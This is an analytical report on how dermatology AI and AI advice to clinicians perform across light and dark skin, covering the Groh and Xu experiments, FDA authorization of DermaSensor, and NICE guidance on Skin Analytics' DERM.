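The team fine-tuned a network on 31,219 clinical images to serve as the AI. On the eight main diseases, it was right for 58% of the images of dark skin and 56% of those of light skin. Half the doctors, chosen at random, received advice from a stronger "AI" that the team made by correcting 65% of the network's wrong answers. Its accuracy was 82% on dark skin and 84% on light skin.

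The table gives accuracy on the eight main diseases with the weaker AI.

| | Dermatologists | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis correct, alone | 27% | 13% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, with advice | 36% | 22% |
| Any listed diagnosis correct, alone | 37% | 17% |
| Any listed diagnosis correct, with advice | 60% | 47% |

Without AI advice, dermatologists' leading diagnoses were 5 percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin across all the images, and primary care physicians' were 3 points less accurate. Advice from the weaker AI widened the primary care physicians' gap by 5 points, both for the leading diagnosis (p = 0.008) and for their whole list of diagnoses (p = 0.048). It did not significantly widen the dermatologists' gap.

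Primary care physicians still improved on dark skin with AI advice, but by less than on light skin. Based on a rough calculation from the overall figures, the accuracy of their leading diagnoses rose from 14% without advice to 25% with it on light skin, and from 11% to 17% on dark skin. By this estimate, the gap grew from about a fifth of their light-skin accuracy to about a third, so higher scores overall don't fully explain the increase.

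### Why equally accurate advice widened the gap

Advice can correct a doctor's mistake or replace a right answer with a wrong one:

accuracy with advice = accuracy alone + mistakes corrected − right answers lost

Correct diagnoses lost to wrong AI advice explain little of the wider accuracy gap between light and dark skin. When the AI was wrong, primary care physicians' accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, which could be chance. Even if the whole loss had been on dark skin, it would have widened the gap by less than 2 points. The gap also widened when Groh and colleagues scored the doctor's whole list of diagnoses. Wrong advice could not lower that score, because they kept the doctor's original three diagnoses in the list.

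Primary care physicians must therefore have corrected fewer mistakes with the AI's help on dark skin, although they made more mistakes there. Suppose they initially diagnose 14% of cases correctly on light skin and 11% on dark skin, and the AI is right in 57% of the remaining cases in both groups. If they adopt a correct suggestion as their leading diagnosis 20% of the time, their accuracy rises to about 24% on light skin and 21% on dark skin, and the gap shrinks slightly. If they still do so 20% of the time on light skin but only 10% of the time on dark skin, accuracy on dark skin rises to only 16%, and the gap grows to nearly 8 points.

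These adoption rates are invented, and the published analysis does not compare the real ones by skin tone. Another possibility is that the AI's correct answers overlapped more with the doctors' own on dark skin, which left it fewer mistakes to correct. Specialists who reviewed the AI's correct answers found that they were often for classic presentations, which doctors also find easier.

Groh and colleagues suggest that the AI prompts doctors to consider diseases they can't rule out, and that generalists know less about what to rule out on dark skin. Prior knowledge does seem to matter. Before any advice, primary care physicians who saw mostly or only white patients were 7 points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin, while dermatologists' patient mix made no significant difference. But judging by the accuracy figures, the main problem seems to have been rejecting correct advice rather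 than accepting wrong advice. A doctor who expects the rash of Lyme disease to be a red bull's-eye may dismiss the AI's correct suggestion when the rash is brown or purple.

Doctors accepted wrong AI advice more often when all three of their own diagnoses were also wrong. In those cases, primary care physicians made the AI's suggestion their leading diagnosis 14% of the time and dermatologists 10%. Replacing one wrong diagnosis with another does not change the accuracy score, but it could lead to more harmful treatment.

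Doctors' trust in the AI also affected how often they switched. On the 236 images where the weaker and stronger AIs gave identical suggestions, primary care physicians changed their lists 54% of the time with the weaker AI and 61% with the stronger one. They had apparently learned from the feedback how reliable their AI was. Both AIs were about equally accurate on light and dark skin, so the feedback gave doctors little reason to trust them less on dark skin.

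The order of the buttons affected both how often doctors adopted the AI's answer and how accurate they were. When the button for adopting it as the leading diagnosis was at the bottom instead of the top, doctors chose it 9 points less often. With the button at the bottom, the accuracy of leading diagnoses made with advice was also 12 points lower for dermatologists and 7 points lower for primary care physicians. The team found no significant evidence that the order affected the skin-tone gap, but these differences show that findings from one screen design may not apply to another.

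### A later experiment in which the gap narrowed

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, including Groh, 2025) tested AI advice on lay users as well as primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. Lay users decided whether a lesion was a melanoma or a mole. The physicians typed diagnoses for rashes and other conditions, mostly four diseases for which the 2024 experiment had found large gaps. Each participant assessed 12 images, half of which showed dark skin (again types V–VI).

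| | Lay users | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 623 | 153 |
| Accuracy alone | 69.7% | 11.5% |
| Accuracy with advice | 75.8% | 33.0% |
| Skin-tone gap alone | 3.2 points | 4.5 points |
| Skin-tone gap with advice | 1.7 points | 2.7 points |

The evidence that the gaps narrowed is weak. For lay users, the gap was statistically significant before advice and not after it, but that does not show the change itself was significant. A direct test of the change gave p = 0.356, and its estimate points toward a slightly wider gap, which contradicts the 1.7 points and suggests an error in one of the figures. The physicians' gap was not significant even before advice. With advice, its 95% interval runs from about 2 points in favor of dark skin to nearly 8 in favor of light skin.

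Xu and colleagues attribute the different results to the accuracy of the advice. They write that in the 2024 experiment, the weaker AI widened primary care physicians' gap but the stronger one narrowed it. This is plausible, because if all doctors adopted a nearly perfect AI's answers, their gap would almost disappear. Random assignment also allows a fairer comparison of the two AIs than separate studies would. However, Groh and colleagues' own account of the experiment discusses only the widening.

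The advice in the later experiment was also more accurate than its models would be in ordinary use. Xu and colleagues chose images so that the AI was right on 10 of each lay user's 12 cases and an average of 9.5 of each physician's. In its own test, the physicians' model had a balanced accuracy of only 48% on the four main diseases (49% on light skin and 43% on dark skin). The experiment shows how physicians respond to mostly correct advice, but not how this model would affect their patients.

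### Explanations written by a language model

Xu and colleagues also varied how the AI justified its answer. Some participants saw only the diagnosis and the AI's confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the important parts of the image, a few similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. GPT-4V was given the AI's diagnosis, right or wrong, and told to justify it.

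Lay users were more influenced by the written explanations than by the diagnosis alone, whether or not the advice was right.

| Change in lay users' accuracy | Diagnosis and confidence only | With written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | +8.6 points | +13.4 points |
| When the AI was wrong | −14.6 points | −21.1 points |

These figures suggest how explanations could magnify a model's own skin-tone gap. If people respond to advice in the same way on both skin tones,

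points added to the gap = (gain when right + loss when wrong) × difference in the AI's accuracy

If an AI is right on 85% of light-skin cases and 70% of dark-skin cases, its advice would widen the gap in lay users' accuracy between light and dark skin by about 3.5 percentage points without an explanation and 5.2 with one. Xu and colleagues did not test this, because they balanced the AI's accuracy across skin tones.

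Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues call this resilience, but the physicians started at 11.5% accuracy and so had few right answers to lose. The 320 medical students who did the same task are a better comparison, because more of them were right only when the AI was right. Written explanations raised physicians' accuracy the least, by 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the diagnosis alone, though the difference was not significant. Specialists may respond differently. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% with AI advice alone to 82.7%. Neither result compares the effect of explanations on light and dark skin.

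Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports a similar suggestion for users in general. Participants who saw the advice before answering tended to defer to it more, but their final accuracy was no different. The doctors in the 2024 experiment had answered before seeing the advice, so this precaution does not prevent the gap from widening.

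Diagnosing a skin condition more accurately may not help people decide what to do about it. In Google's experiment, 60% of people using their usual tools chose an appropriate next step, such as home treatment or an urgent appointment. AI advice did not significantly improve that share, and even the dermatologists' answers raised it only to 63.5%. People with AI advice were slightly more likely to choose a less urgent step than a dermatologist would (30% compared with 27%). Sayres and Liu do not report these results by skin tone.

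### How far the results apply to a clinic

The main objection to the 2024 experiment is that doctors saw one image and knew nothing about the patient. In a clinic, they could ask about itching, a tick bite or a new medicine, feel the skin and look at the rest of the body. This information might help most when redness is hard to see, so the accuracy gap between light and dark skin could be smaller in person. Before seeing the AI's advice, primary care physicians also chose to refer dark-skinned patients to a dermatologist 4.4 percentage points more often than light-skinned ones. These referrals might prevent some of the harm from the physicians' lower accuracy on dark skin.

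For the 2024 experiment, the team selected eight diseases likely to show a gap, so the average gap across all skin disease may be smaller. *Man, Machine, or Both*, a commentary on AI in dermoscopy, similarly objects to tests on lesions that researchers have already selected, cropped and confirmed, because cases in a clinic are unselected and poorly lit. In the 2024 experiment, dermatologists had confirmed the diagnoses by looking at the images, without new biopsies or examinations.

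A less obvious weakness is that only about 90 images showed one of the main diseases on dark skin. The statistical tests allowed for differences between doctors but not for the choice of images, so a few unusual images could have strongly influenced the result. Repeating the study with new images would be more informative than repeating it with more doctors and the same images.

*Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*, by Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026), includes no such repeat. They searched for studies that compared how accurately doctors or medical students diagnosed conditions on light and dark skin, and found 16. Accuracy was lower on dark skin in 11, higher in three and not significantly different in two. Only the 2024 experiment tested AI advice, but the search was done before Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine*. Thirteen studies used quizzes or similar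 experiments, and none took place where most patients have darker skin. Ding and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low.

### What a test before use would need

Testing the model alone would not have revealed the wider gap in the 2024 experiment. Neither would testing it with dermatologists, if the product was meant for primary care. Developers need to test the product with the people who will use it, showing them the same screen and explanations they will see in practice. They also need to include the AI's mistakes at the rate they occur in practice on each skin tone, instead of choosing images on which it does well.

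Each participant should diagnose the same cases before and after seeing the AI's advice. Developers can then compare how often people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice on light and dark skin, which would help explain any change in the accuracy gap. The cases should include the patient's history and have a similar mix of diseases on both skin tones. Participants should also choose whether to treat, refer or biopsy, because these decisions affect the patient more directly than the diagnosis does.

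Reader studies, in which doctors assess stored cases with and without a device, can include most of this. Developers already run them for some products, including DermaSensor, a skin cancer device for primary care. If advice raised accuracy by 11 points on light skin and 6 on dark skin, as in the rough calculation for 2024, a study would need about 480 paired answers on each skin tone to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between those gains. It would need more if many answers came from the same doctors and images, because those answers would not be independent.

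## What the US regulator saw before it authorized DermaSensor

DermaSensor is a handheld device that helps doctors decide whether to refer a patient with a suspicious skin lesion to a dermatologist. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized it on January 12, 2024, for use by physicians who are not dermatologists. Innolitics (2024) reproduces the FDA's decision summary, which breaks down the training data and the main trial by skin type. The trial included only seven melanomas or severely atypical moles on dark skin.

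### How the device works

The doctor places a probe's tip on the lesion. A xenon lamp sends white light into the skin through an optical fiber, and a second fiber collects the light that scatters back. A spectrometer measures how much light returns at each wavelength, and an algorithm analyzes the measurements at 47 wavelengths between 360 and 810 nanometers, a range slightly wider than visible light. According to DermaSensor's *Clinical Compendium 2025* (2025), the device takes five recordings of each lesion, and the patterns that suggest cancer correspond to features such as the size of cell nuclei and the density of pigment-producing cells.

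The screen then displays either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further." An "Investigate Further" result includes a score from 1 to 10, and a higher score means the spectrum more closely resembles those of known cancers. The FDA authorized the device only for patients aged 40 and over with lesions that a doctor already considers suspicious.

DermaSensor is a spectrometer with its own lamp, so it avoids some problems of photography, such as dim rooms and cameras that change colors. But its light passes through the pigmented outer layer of the skin twice, on the way in and on the way out, and melanin absorbs light, blue more than red. The company nevertheless says the technology is "unaffected by the underlying melanin content of the skin."

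Melanin can change the shape of a spectrum as well as its brightness. In an invented example, the pigment in lighter skin lets through 90% of blue light and 97% of red light on each pass, while the pigment in darker skin lets through 50% and 80%. After two passes, 81% of the blue light and 94% of the red remain for lighter skin, compared with 25% and 64% for darker skin. An algorithm can learn to allow for melanin's effect if its training data include enough benign and malignant lesions on dark skin.

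### The training and tuning data

The table shows how many people of each skin type supplied data for training, for tuning and for the main trial, DERM-SUCCESS.

| Skin type | Training | Tuning | DERM-SUCCESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 67 (6.3%) | 64 (14.6%) | 99 (9.9%) |
| II | 332 (31.1%) | 160 (36.5%) | 278 (27.7%) |
| III | 244 (22.9%) | 91 (20.8%) | 352 (35.0%) |
| IV | 46 (4.3%) | 50 (11.4%) | 148 (14.7%) |
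| V | 8 (0.7%) | 54 (12.3%) | 110 (10.9%) |
| VI | 3 (0.3%) | 16 (3.7%) | 18 (1.8%) |
| Unknown | 367 (34.4%) | 3 (0.7%) | 0 |

Only 11 of the 1,067 people in the training data were known to have dark skin. If the people whose skin type was unknown had the same mix as the rest, about six more would have had dark skin. The data contained 2,293 lesions, nearly 700 of them cancers or severely atypical moles. The FDA's summary lists diagnoses and skin types separately, so the training data may have included no cancers on dark skin.

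Developers use tuning data to adjust a trained algorithm, for example by choosing the threshold for flagging a lesion. DermaSensor's tuning data were more varied, with 70 dark-skinned people out of 438. Developers could have used them to detect a threshold that was too high for dark skin, but only if enough of those 70 people had cancer, and the summary does not give that number either. The algorithm flagged 221 of the 229 high-risk lesions in the tuning data (96.5%) and cleared 28 of the 136 benign lesions that doctors had biopsied (20.6%).

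### The main trial

DERM-SUCCESS ran from 2020 to 2022 at 18 primary care sites in the United States and four in Australia. Thirty primary care doctors enrolled 1,005 participants with 1,579 lesions that the doctors suspected were cancer. They recorded their assessment of each lesion and scanned it with the device, but neither they nor the patients saw the result. The doctors then biopsied every lesion, and two to five specialist pathologists determined the diagnosis.

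The biopsies found 224 high-risk lesions: 90 basal cell carcinomas, 86 squamous cell carcinomas, 29 melanomas and 19 severely atypical moles.

| | Device | Primary care doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95.5% (91.7–97.6%) | 83.0% (77.7–87.3%) |
| Specificity | 20.7% (18.5–23.1%) | 54.2% (50.7–57.6%) |
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.74 |

The device missed fewer cancers than the doctors, largely because it flagged more lesions. It flagged 1,288 of the 1,579 lesions, and about five in six of the flagged lesions were benign. If the doctors had referred enough patients to match its sensitivity, their estimated specificity would have been 9.0%, so the device was still better, but by less than it appears from sensitivity alone. The FDA accepted the low specificity because missing a cancer, particularly a melanoma, is much worse than an unnecessary referral.

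Sensitivity was also lower for melanoma, the most dangerous of the three cancers, than it was overall. The device flagged 24 of the 29 melanomas, or 83%, with a 95% interval from 64% to 94%. In a separate test on 64 lesions, agreement between repeat scans was 46% for negative results, which the FDA called low.

### Results by skin type

In a press release before the authorization, DermaSensor (2023) reported a sensitivity of 96% for skin types I–III and 92% for types IV–VI. The later compendium gives 96.5% and 92.2%. Only one pair of counts fits both these percentages and the trial's totals: 167 of 173 high-risk lesions in the first group and 47 of 51 in the second. (The press release counted 48 cancers in the second group, which does not fit.)

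| | Types I–III | Types IV–VI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 729 | 276 |
| High-risk lesions flagged | 167 of 173 | 47 of 51 |
| Sensitivity, with Wilson interval | 96.5% (92.6–98.4%) | 92.2% (81.5–96.9%) |
| Specificity, with company's interval | 18.7% (16.2–21.5%) | 25.1% (20.9–29.7%) |
| AUROC | 0.779 | 0.764 |

The device missed 7.8% of high-risk lesions on skin types IV–VI and 3.5% on types I–III, though the company describes the sensitivities as similar. By a rough calculation, the true difference in sensitivity could be anywhere from 2 points in favor of types IV–VI to 15 points in favor of types I–III. The trial can rule out a gap as large as DeepDerm's on the Stanford photographs, but not a smaller one that would still matter to patients.

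The difference in specificity is less likely to be due to chance, since a similar calculation puts it between about 2 and 11 percentage points. The device flagged a smaller share of both malignant and benign lesions on skin types IV–VI, as DeepDerm did on dark skin, though the differences were much smaller. Its scores may run slightly lower on darker skin, or the two groups may have had different kinds of benign lesions. The results do not establish that melanin has no effect.

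Of the trial's 1,005 participants, 976 described themselves as White and seven as Black or African American. Because only 29 gave any answer other than White, at least 247 of the 276 people with skin types IV–VI must have described themselves as White, as must at least 99 of the 128 with types V–VI.

The trial defined type V as skin that very rarely burns and tans very easily, which describes some people whose untanned skin is fairly light. A result for types IV–VI is therefore mostly a result for White people who tan well, and provides little evidence of how the device performs on Black patients.

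### Melanoma on darker skin

The FDA also examined melanoma separately by skin type. Its figures combine melanomas with severely atypical moles, so it is unclear how many of the lesions were cancers. The table below compares the device's results in DERM-SUCCESS with those of a reader study, in which 77 primary care doctors judged images from the trial before and after seeing the device's result.

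| Skin type | Flagged by device | Lesions in reader study | Doctors' sensitivity alone | Doctors' sensitivity with device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 10 of 10 | 4 | 74.0% | 81.2% |
| II | 11 of 12 | 9 | 80.7% | 86.1% |
| III | 11 of 14 | 7 | 59.6% | 75.1% |
| IV | 4 of 5 | 2 | 72.7% | 57.8% |
| V | 5 of 6 | 3 | 45.5% | 48.1% |
| VI | 1 of 1 | 0 | – | – |

The device flagged 10 of 12 lesions (83%) on skin types IV–VI, with a 95% Wilson interval from 55% to 95%. It flagged 6 of 7 on types V–VI alone, with an interval from 49% to 97%.

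The FDA compared the device with the trial's doctors, who had identified eight of the same 12 lesions without it, and called the results "suggestive of a margin of safety." The device identified two more lesions than the doctors, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison also favors whichever side flags more lesions. In the FDA's melanoma analysis, the device flagged 236 of the 321 benign lesions (74%) on skin types IV–VI. A device that flagged lesions at random at that rate would catch at least 10 of 12 about a third of the time.

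In the reader study, doctors' average sensitivity over the lesions rose with the device from 72% to 81% on skin types I–III but fell from 56% to 52% on types IV–V. The FDA nevertheless concluded in its summary that the device improved doctors' performance for patients aged 40 and over with skin types I–VI. Its figures for that age group show the same decline for type IV, and there were no melanomas on type VI skin to assess.

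Only five lesions were on skin types IV–V, so a single wrong "Monitor" result could have caused the decline. The sample is too small to show that the device harms doctors' decisions on darker skin, but the result is also no evidence that the device helps. The gains the FDA relied on, such as a rise in referral sensitivity from 82.0% to 91.4% in another reader study with 108 doctors, are averages over mostly light-skinned patients.

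### Warnings and excluded sites

The FDA responded to the shortage of data partly through a precaution on the device's label, which Innolitics reproduces. It says that doctors should decide whether to refer patients with skin types IV–VI and a suspicious pigmented lesion mainly on their own clinical concern, because there is less evidence of the device's sensitivity for melanoma in these patients. A "Monitor" result should therefore not lead a worried doctor to delay referral.

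The precaution reduces the risk of a false all-clear, but it leaves these patients relying on their doctors' judgment, which the device was supposed to improve. In the trial, doctors missed four of the 12 melanomas or atypical moles on skin types IV–VI. In the 2024 experiment by Groh and colleagues, primary care physicians were also less accurate on dark skin before they received any AI advice.

The precaution also works only if doctors know about it, and the company's publicity has had a different emphasis. Five months before the authorization, David Leffell, who led the skin-type analysis and sits on the company's scientific advisory board, said in Practical Dermatology's *DermaSensor Device Can Help Detect Skin Cancer Across Skin Tones* (2023) that the device "can be used reliably in individuals of color." The 2025 compendium includes the full precaution in its list of label warnings,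 but its summary of the skin-type analysis leaves out the advice to rely on clinical concern. The summary notes that there is less data on melanoma in types IV–VI and states that skin color has not been found to affect the results.

The label also excludes lesions on the palms and soles and under the nails, which neither the trial nor the training data covered. These are the typical sites of acral lentiginous melanoma. Going by Culp and Lunsford's US figures, a doctor who follows the label can use the device on nearly all melanomas in White patients, but on only about half of those in Black patients.

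Excluding palms, soles and nails is sensible as a safety measure, since a doctor should not rely on a device where nobody has tested it. But it also left less evidence on dark skin, because it removed many of the melanomas that dark-skinned patients could have contributed to the trial. In its summary, the FDA attributes the small number of dark-skinned participants to their lower incidence of skin cancer, "particularly considering" that the study left out these sites.

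The company tested the device only on melanoma and the two common carcinomas, so doctors should not use it on a lesion that suggests anything else. This part of the label is harder to follow than a limit based on location, because a doctor can easily see that a lesion is on the sole of a foot but may not recognize a rare skin lymphoma. Two-thirds of the cancers on dark skin in the Stanford photographs were uncommon kinds.

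### The post-market study

The FDA also required the company to keep testing the device after it went on sale. According to Practical Dermatology's *FDA Gives Nod to Marketing DermaSensor for Skin Lesion Evaluation*, the tests must involve patients from demographic groups representative of the US population, including groups with few melanomas in the earlier studies. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncology*, a 2026 review, describes this as a requirement to test the device on skin types IV–VI.

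The registered study has no such criterion. Syfrah (2024), a website that copies trial registrations, lists a target of 396 participants aged 40 or over, from any ethnic group, with a lesion suspected of being melanoma. Primary care doctors decide whether to biopsy the lesion, first without the device's result and then with it. The main outcome is the device's sensitivity. The study excludes lesions on the palms, soles and nails, as the earlier trial did.

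As of June 2026, the study was still listed as recruiting at one site in Florida and one in North Carolina, although ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *DermaSensor Postmarket Surveillance Study* lists three locations. The company expects to finish collecting the main results in April 2027 and to end the study in September 2027. It last updated the entry in October 2024, the month the study began, so the public record does not show how many people have joined or what their skin types are.

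Even if it recruits all 396 people, the study may add little evidence on dark skin. In the FDA's melanoma analysis of DERM-SUCCESS, about one lesion in 20 was a melanoma or severely atypical mole. At that rate, and with one lesion per person, the new study would find about 20 such lesions. If the mix of skin types were also similar, about five would be on types IV–VI, including about three on types V–VI. The two studies together would then have about ten on dark skin. The FDA and the company may have agreed on recruitment targets that are not listed in the registry, but without them the study is too small to answer the question it was meant to address.

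Independent studies have not yet filled the gap. Jaklitsch, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective evaluation of an AI-enabled elastic scattering spectroscopy device for triage*, tested the device on 150 lesions that had worried patients at dermatology clinics. It flagged all 22 cancers but cleared only 12 of the 128 benign lesions. Three of the cancers were melanomas, too few to compare results across skin types.

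### Could a larger trial have come first?

Defenders of the FDA's decision can point to how rare melanoma is on darker skin. If the device flagged 54 of 60 melanomas on darker skin, the 95% Wilson interval would be about 80% to 95%, which would be reasonable evidence of safety. DERM-SUCCESS found 12 melanomas or atypical moles on skin types IV–VI among 1,005 participants, so finding 60 would take about 5,000 participants. Finding 60 on types V–VI alone would take about 8,600. DERM-SUCCESS took about two years, so at the same pace these larger trials would take about 10 and 17 years.

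The shortage is worse for Black patients. Culp and Lunsford counted about 360 melanomas a year among Black Americans. If 46% of these are acral lentiginous and therefore mostly on excluded sites, fewer than 200 a year remain nationwide. The company also could not search old records for biopsied lesions, as the Stanford team did, because the probe has to measure a lesion before anyone removes it. Waiting for this evidence would have denied the device to everyone, including patients whose doctors miss cancers it would flag.

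The opposing argument is that the FDA allowed doctors to use the device on a group for whom the evidence could not show that it worked. Once a product is on sale, its maker has less reason to pay to recruit patients who are hard to find. An FDA advisory panel raised this concern in July 2022, a year and a half before the authorization. According to the FDA's summary of the meeting, the panel unanimously wanted studies to include all skin types. The panel would let a study go ahead without some skin types, but worried that companies might lose the motivation to collect data from darker-skinned people afterward. Some members wanted the FDA to require later studies.

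Melanoma is rare on dark skin, which is a good reason not to demand 60 cases from an ordinary primary care trial. But it does not justify including only seven Black participants in the trial, or only 11 people known to have dark skin in the training data. The company could have recruited at clinics with more Black patients and scanned benign lesions, which are common, to test directly its claim about melanin by checking whether scores shift with it. This would not have measured sensitivity for melanoma. The company could also have looked for melanomas at specialist clinics, where they are more common, although results there might not apply to primary care.

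The FDA could also have authorized the device for fewer patients. DERM-SUCCESS enrolled adults from age 22, but the authorization excludes those under 40, among whom the device flagged five of seven melanomas or atypical moles. The authorization does cover pigmented lesions on skin types V–VI, for which there were also seven cases, six of them flagged. Excluding those lesions would have matched the evidence more closely and still let doctors use the device for suspected carcinomas on dark skin. The precaution about clinical concern comes close to such an exclusion, but a doctor could more easily overlook it.

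### The FDA's 2026 rules for similar devices

The FDA has since set more detailed requirements for subgroup evidence for a related class of device. The Federal Register's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), a final order that took effect in April 2026, covers skin-cancer devices for dermatologists and other physicians trained to diagnose the disease. DermaSensor belongs to a separate class for physicians without that training, so the order does not apply to it, but the order shows what the FDA now expects.

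The order requires a company to test its device on people who represent the intended patients in age, body site and skin type, and to analyze the device's own accuracy for each relevant subgroup. The company must also show that doctors are more accurate with the device than without it. The label must describe the people whose data trained the algorithm, report performance for all clinically relevant subgroups, and identify any groups for whom the company has not validated the device. The company must also collect data after the device goes on sale, unless the FDA decides the earlier evidence is sufficient.

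The order requires at least 90% sensitivity for lesions likely to spread, such as melanomas, unless the company can justify a lower figure. It does not require 90% in each subgroup or set a minimum number of cancers for each skin type. DermaSensor flagged 37 of 41 melanomas or severely atypical moles in patients aged 40 and over, or 90.2%, which would just meet the threshold. One commenter wanted the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed 90%. DermaSensor's interval starts at 77%, so it would have failed that test even with all skin types combined. The new rules would help doctors see that a device had been tested on seven dark-skin lesions, but they would not necessarily make a company test more.

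The order adds a general timetable for post-market studies, which addresses the panel's concern about motivation. The FDA expects to approve a study plan within 90 days of clearing a device. The company should enroll the first participant within six months of that approval, half within 24 months and all within 36. DermaSensor's registered dates fit this timetable almost exactly. The 90 days after its authorization ended on April 11, 2024, the study began that October, and the last main results are planned for April 11, 2027. If the same milestones apply, the company should have enrolled half its participants, about 198 people, by April 2026.

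## Two systems bought by public health services in England and the Basque Country

Once a regulator has allowed a company to sell a device, a health service deciding whether to pay for it can ask for evidence that the regulator did not. The National Health Service (NHS) in England and Osakidetza, the public health service of Spain's Basque Country, have both paid for skin-cancer AI with very little evidence of how it performs on dark skin. Under national guidance in England, a clinician should check the AI's results for dark-skinned patients while the company collects more data. The Basque government states in its register of algorithms that no equality measures are necessary.

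### What DERM may decide without a doctor

Skin Analytics, a London company, makes DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), which NHS services have used since 2020. When a family doctor suspects skin cancer, the patient joins an urgent pathway that should confirm it or rule it out within 28 days. UK dermatology services receive 1.2 million referrals a year. About 60% are urgent, and only 6% of those turn out to be skin cancer, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use.

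At sites that use DERM, staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a dermoscopic lens. DERM labels it as melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma, basal cell carcinoma, one of three conditions that can precede or resemble cancer, or benign. If a lesion fits several labels, DERM returns the most serious. An NHS dermatologist then reviews the lesions that DERM labels as cancer or precancer. A patient whose lesion it labels as benign can leave the urgent pathway without a doctor having looked at the image.

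DERM's label, Skin Analytics' *Instructions for Use* (2026), allows hospitals to act on its output "without any review from a human clinician." Hospitals can also choose a second read, in which a dermatologist also checks the benign results. Without this second read, a missed cancer is more dangerous than with DermaSensor, which leaves the decision to the doctor using it.

DERM's label, like DermaSensor's, excludes lesions on the palms and soles and under the nails, so patients with these lesions go to a dermatologist instead. Most people with acral lentiginous melanoma therefore cannot benefit from any time DERM saves. According to the label, DERM also does not screen for rare cancers such as Merkel cell carcinoma, which staff may not recognize in advance.

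### The evidence NICE weighed

NICE's draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (August 2024), called for more research before the NHS could use DERM. The final version, published in May 2025, lets NHS services use DERM for three years while the company collects evidence.

Two of the studies that NICE considered compared DERM with dermatologists, who saw patients in person in DERM-003 and assessed images remotely in DERM-005. The table gives both studies' results for all skin cancers, with 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity.

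| | DERM's sensitivity | Dermatologists' sensitivity | DERM's specificity | Dermatologists' specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DERM-003 | 96.0% (92.6–98.0%) | 93.8% (90.0–96.3%) | 45.0% | 77.4% |
| DERM-005 | 94.0% (84.7–98.1%) | 97.0% (88.7–99.5%) | 73.3% | 71.9% |

NICE's committee found no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than dermatologists, but neither study was designed to show that the two were equivalent. DERM-005 included only 67 cancers, and its percentages imply that DERM missed four and the dermatologists missed two. NICE also had the company's own NHS data on 85,955 lesions, which gave a sensitivity of 97% for cancer and 95% for melanoma. Only 27,747 of those lesions had final outcomes and came from hospital services that used a recent version of DERM.

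NIHR ARC KSS's *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, a government-commissioned evaluation at four NHS sites, found that dermatologists doing the second read overturned 36% of the discharges DERM proposed, or 754 cases. Seven of those were cancers, mostly low-risk basal cell carcinomas. These figures imply about 2,100 proposed discharges, so DERM alone would have missed roughly one cancer for every 300 discharges. The second read also created extra work, since hospital dermatologists later discharged 307 of the 754 cases.

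### Results on black and brown skin

The trials contained almost no evidence on dark skin. In DERM-003, only 2.2% of participants had skin types IV–VI, and nobody with types V–VI had cancer. Marsden, Morgan and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology*, suggest that only data collected after a product is in use may be able to establish how well it works on darker skin.

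DERM has been in use for six years. Skin Analytics reports that it has assessed more than 260,000 NHS patients, and staff have recorded skin type V or VI in 6–8% of cases. If that share held throughout, DERM has assessed roughly 16,000 to 21,000 patients with these skin types. The company says DERM has correctly identified every melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma and basal cell carcinoma it has assessed in these patients since 2020, but does not say how many cancers there were.

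The result means little without the number of cancers. If DERM caught five cancers out of five, the lower bound of the 95% Wilson interval for its sensitivity would be 57%. The lower bound would be 84% for 20 out of 20 and 93% for 50 out of 50.

The company's other figures allow a rough estimate of how many cancers in its data came from Black and Asian patients. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, a poster by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues covering December 2023 to November 2025, reports 9,643 cancers with known outcomes, including 1,889 melanomas. Black and Asian people account for less than 0.5% of UK skin cancer diagnoses. If their share was the same among DERM's patients, they had at most about 48 of these cancers, including about nine melanomas. Detecting all 48 would rule out a very large gap in sensitivity for cancers overall. But even if DERM detected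 all nine melanomas, the confidence interval for its melanoma sensitivity would start at 70%.

It is also unclear how many patients recorded as types V–VI have dark skin. According to the company, only 4.5% of patients on the urgent pathway nationally are Black, Asian or of mixed ethnicity, yet 6–8% of DERM's cases are labeled V or VI. The hospitals that use DERM may serve more diverse areas, but some of the patients labeled V or VI may be White people who tan easily, as in DermaSensor's trial.

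Larger datasets published in 2026 don't resolve this. The poster reports a sensitivity of 96.9% for melanoma, and the instructions for DERM's latest version report the same figure for its standard setup, but neither breaks down its results by skin type. Everyone who wrote the poster works for the company.

DERM could discriminate even though it analyzes only the image and receives no demographic facts, because an image shows skin color. Skin Analytics argues that this design makes discrimination impossible, but the three models the Stanford team tested also received only images, and two of them missed far more cancers on dark skin.

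### What NICE concluded about dark skin

NICE's committee accepted that the company's data suggested DERM was as accurate on black and brown skin as on white skin, but thought there was too little data to be sure. It therefore recommended that a healthcare professional review the results for all patients with black or brown skin. NICE's *Equality impact assessment* (2025) notes that no new data on these patients emerged during the consultation, so NICE must have relaxed its draft position for another reason.

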